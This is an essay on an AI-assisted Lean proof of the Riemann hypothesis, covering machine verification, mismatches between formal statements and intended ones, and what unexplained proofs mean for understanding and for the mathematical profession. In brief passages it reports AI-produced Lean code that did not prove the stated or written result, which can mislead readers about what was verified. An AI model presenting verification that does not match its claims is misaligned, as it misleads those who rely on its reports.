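where π(x) is the number of primes up to x and li(x) is a standard estimate of it. For x = 10²⁰ there are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes, and the estimate can be wrong by at most 1.8 × 10¹⁰, less than one part in 100 million. Computers have counted the primes that far, but the bound also holds for numbers too large for any count.

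### What the computer checks

Alpöge's code is in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. According to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), the main reason to use Lean is Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that people have already written in this form. A small part of Lean, the kernel, rejects a proof if any step does not follow by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier steps.

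Once a proof checker has verified every step of a proof, it makes no difference who or what wrote the steps. Claude could have guessed most of them and the theorem would be just as certain, so people can use the result without settling whether Claude knows any mathematics. People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have no such checker for its answers.

But Lean has had bugs, and code can prove something other than what people think it proves. In his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code. Nine days later, the communities that develop Lean and its library, Mathlib, answered all four for Alpöge's proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

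| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean? | Yes. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. |
| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it without errors. |
| Does the code prove that exact statement? | Yes. Two independent tools compared the statements. |
| Is the proof valid, and not the result of a bug? | Yes. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. |

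Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that, assuming standard set theory, they cannot accept a false proof. Others repeated the work. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The fastest checker that Sutherland (2026) lists in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer.

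Human readers are much slower. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models.

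### The statement still needs a reader

Lean can't check whether a statement matches what its author meant. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number of 3 or more. Buzzard shows a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because it allows the numbers to be 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That slip would soon be noticed, since Lean would reject every attempted proof. A slip that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. If somebody typed a condition that no number can meet, such as n being both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would cover no cases and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

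The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough for a number theorist to read. It is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a trivial zero (−2, −4, −6 and so on) nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. Excluding s = 1 ensures that this assigned value can't affect the result. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

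Other statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups. He also found that, of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who sees Lean code attached to a paper could easily assume so.

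People have to understand what a theorem says even if nobody follows its proof. Otherwise, the computer may correctly check a proof of the wrong statement without anyone noticing.

### Knowing that it is true and understanding why

By most definitions of knowledge, mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, because a dependable process has established it, but few could say why it is true. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted proofs by how "digested" they were. A readable proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, ranked first. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, ranked second. People could technically read it, but it still needed a proper write-up. The Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, ranked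 last.

Mathematicians had a similar argument about the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of countries and had a computer check them. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that no mathematician could survey the whole proof. He compared relying on the computer to imagined Martians accepting "Simon says" as a proof because their greatest mathematician, Simon, had been so successful. He argued that this reliance made the theorem depend partly on evidence about a machine, as in an experimental science.

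Lean weakens the comparison with Simon. The Martians have only his word, but anyone with a large enough computer can run several independent checkers on Alpöge's files. As Tymoczko said, some of the evidence for the proof is still evidence about machines, but it is better evidence than a tired referee's judgment.

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston wrote that people wanted to understand the four-colour theorem as well as know that it was true. He thought the dispute over the theorem had little to do with doubt. He thought the important question was how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of the answer.

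One step of the Riemann proof shows what understanding adds. Any nontrivial zero off the critical line has a partner on the other side, so a zero with real part 0.4 would require another with real part 0.6. The proof therefore only has to rule out zeros to the right of the line. Someone who understands this step can reuse it for other functions with the same symmetry, and can see that it fails for functions without it. Someone who knows only that Lean accepted the step can't tell where else it would work.

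De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, whose ideas people can grasp and use. They argue that in the past nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without grasping some of its main ideas, so a proof was usually both logical and intelligible. They conclude that a certified answer alone doesn't really solve a problem. But they consider it at least as serious a fault to offer insight without a complete proof. One of their examples is Thurston, whose critics complained that doing this with a major result could delay a whole field. Whether to call the Riemann hypothesis "solved" is mostly a question of words. What people can do with the proof matters more, and so far they can do little with its hardest part.

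In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields Medalists declared that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but called solving them a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. This used to be a good proxy, because a mathematician who solved a famous problem had nearly always understood something new. AI has weakened the link between solving problems and understanding, as it has the link between exam scores and good medical care.

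An answer can be easy to check and still need explaining. The AI model Fable produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map can be reversed by another polynomial map. A mathematician can confirm the counterexample by computing one determinant and checking that two different inputs give the same output. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Tao noted that it is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. That suggests an underlying structure, which could lead to other examples once somebody understands it.

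People may not need to do this themselves. A later version of Claude might extend the Riemann argument to other functions, with Lean checking the result, while no human follows either proof. If that works, mathematics can progress without human understanding, and the people who lose most will be those who wanted to understand it. People would still have to decide which results are worth having and read the statements, which gets harder as the definitions become less familiar.

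### Using the result first and studying it later

People can use a theorem as soon as they know it is true. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers, but he could prove that it always works only by assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a larger family of functions. Alpöge's proof covers the functions that the test needs, so the test is now known to work without that assumption. The practical gain is small, though, because mathematicians have had another fast test that needs no unproven assumption since 2002.

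Tao (2026) wrote that settling the main question about the Navier–Stokes equations wouldn't radically change how anyone models the weather. Mathematicians valued the problem largely for the advances they expected to make by working on it, and Tao worried that an AI-generated solution could spoil it as a source of such advances.

Defenders of AI proofs can answer that people can study a proof afterwards, and work on the Riemann proof began at once. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that it proves the same five theorems. A more readable edition is longer, at about 300,000 lines.

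An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three stages. A very difficult estimate limits how far certain weighted counts of primes can rise above their expected values. Well-understood methods then show that a zero to the right of the critical line would break this limit, and the symmetry of the zeros rules out any to the left. Most of what people don't yet understand about the argument is in the estimate. Rubinstein's own guide had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

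Unlike a learned weather model, the proof lays out every step for people to study. But the four-colour theorem shows that simplifying a proof may not be enough to make it understandable. By 1997 another team had reduced the number of arrangements to 633, but they still needed a computer to check them. For Fermat's Last Theorem, understanding came first. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), the Lean proof that Anthropic completed in 2026 follows an explanation that mathematicians published in 1995.

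Language models can help write explanations, as they did for Rubinstein's guide, but Lean checks only the formal proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. A student could work through the written proof believing that a computer had confirmed it, when the computer had confirmed a different argument. Whether Claude understands the Riemann proof therefore matters to someone who asks Claude to explain it, even though it makes no difference to the theorem.

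### Intellectual debt

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared releasing hastily written code to going into debt. A little debt speeds up the work, but programmers who don't repay it by improving the code lose more and more time working around its faults. O'Sullivan (2026) writes in *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI* that Cunningham's programmers owed understanding. In 2019 Jonathan Zittrain extended the idea to any answer people use before they can explain it, giving aspirin as one example, and called the result "intellectual debt".

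Aspirin was worth using before anyone knew how it worked, but Zittrain pointed out that this kind of intellectual debt adds up. If pharmacologists know how two drugs work, they can often predict whether the combination is dangerous. Otherwise, someone has to test it. With n unexplained drugs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 drugs require 45 tests and 100 drugs require 4,950, without counting combinations of three or more.

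Theorems don't have side effects of this kind. Each one includes the exact conditions under which it holds, so a checked proof that uses 100 unexplained theorems is as certain as one that uses none. Theorems also don't go out of date, as a list of drug interactions does when a new drug is introduced. The debt is therefore harmless when people need only the result, as users of Miller's test do.

The backlog of proofs that are not yet understood grows when proofs arrive faster than people can explain them. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once in October 2026. If 50 specialists could each digest two papers a year, they would need about seven years to get through them. A similar release every year would leave them further behind each time. AI could speed up the explaining too, but only if people can trust its explanations.

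Debt in the definitions is worse because it can lead to errors. A wrong definition in a library affects every later statement that uses it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into a form that computers can check, but they are deeply concerned by calls to do it as quickly as possible. They write that doing it poorly would probably cause lasting damage.

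O'Sullivan argues that generative AI has made intellectual debt routine. An institution that bought a prediction system had to decide what to use it for, but now almost anyone who writes at work can take on the debt without making such a decision. Essays and analysts' reports used to be signs that the writer understood the subject, as long proofs were. O'Sullivan cites an MIT experiment with 54 participants, in which those who wrote essays with ChatGPT remembered less of their essays. The study was small and covered only one task, and poor recall doesn't show that people have become worse at learning.

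Most of this debt is also riskier than the mathematical kind. An unexplained theorem is at least true, because a kernel has checked its proof, but the analyst's report has had no such check. If she can't explain its conclusions, she will also have trouble noticing when one is wrong.

### Who will be left to explain the proofs

Someone has to explain these proofs, and many of the people who would do it may leave the field. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI's October release, and so before the Riemann proof.

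These are expectations, and some respondents will stay. People worried about AI may also have been more likely to answer. But if even half of that 70% left, the field would lose about a third of its young researchers, who would otherwise have spent decades explaining proofs and training others to do so. These mathematicians would leave before fully acquiring that skill, unlike doctors who may lose one they already had by relying on AI.

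Thurston saw something similar happen on a small scale without any AI. As a young man he quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, mathematicians were advising one another to avoid the subject because he was "cleaning it out". He thought people left partly because his papers gave them results without the way of thinking behind them, not because he had used up the good problems. When he later worked on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he put his effort into explaining his ideas and was slow to publish proofs. This left others room to prove their own theorems, and by his account the field thrived.
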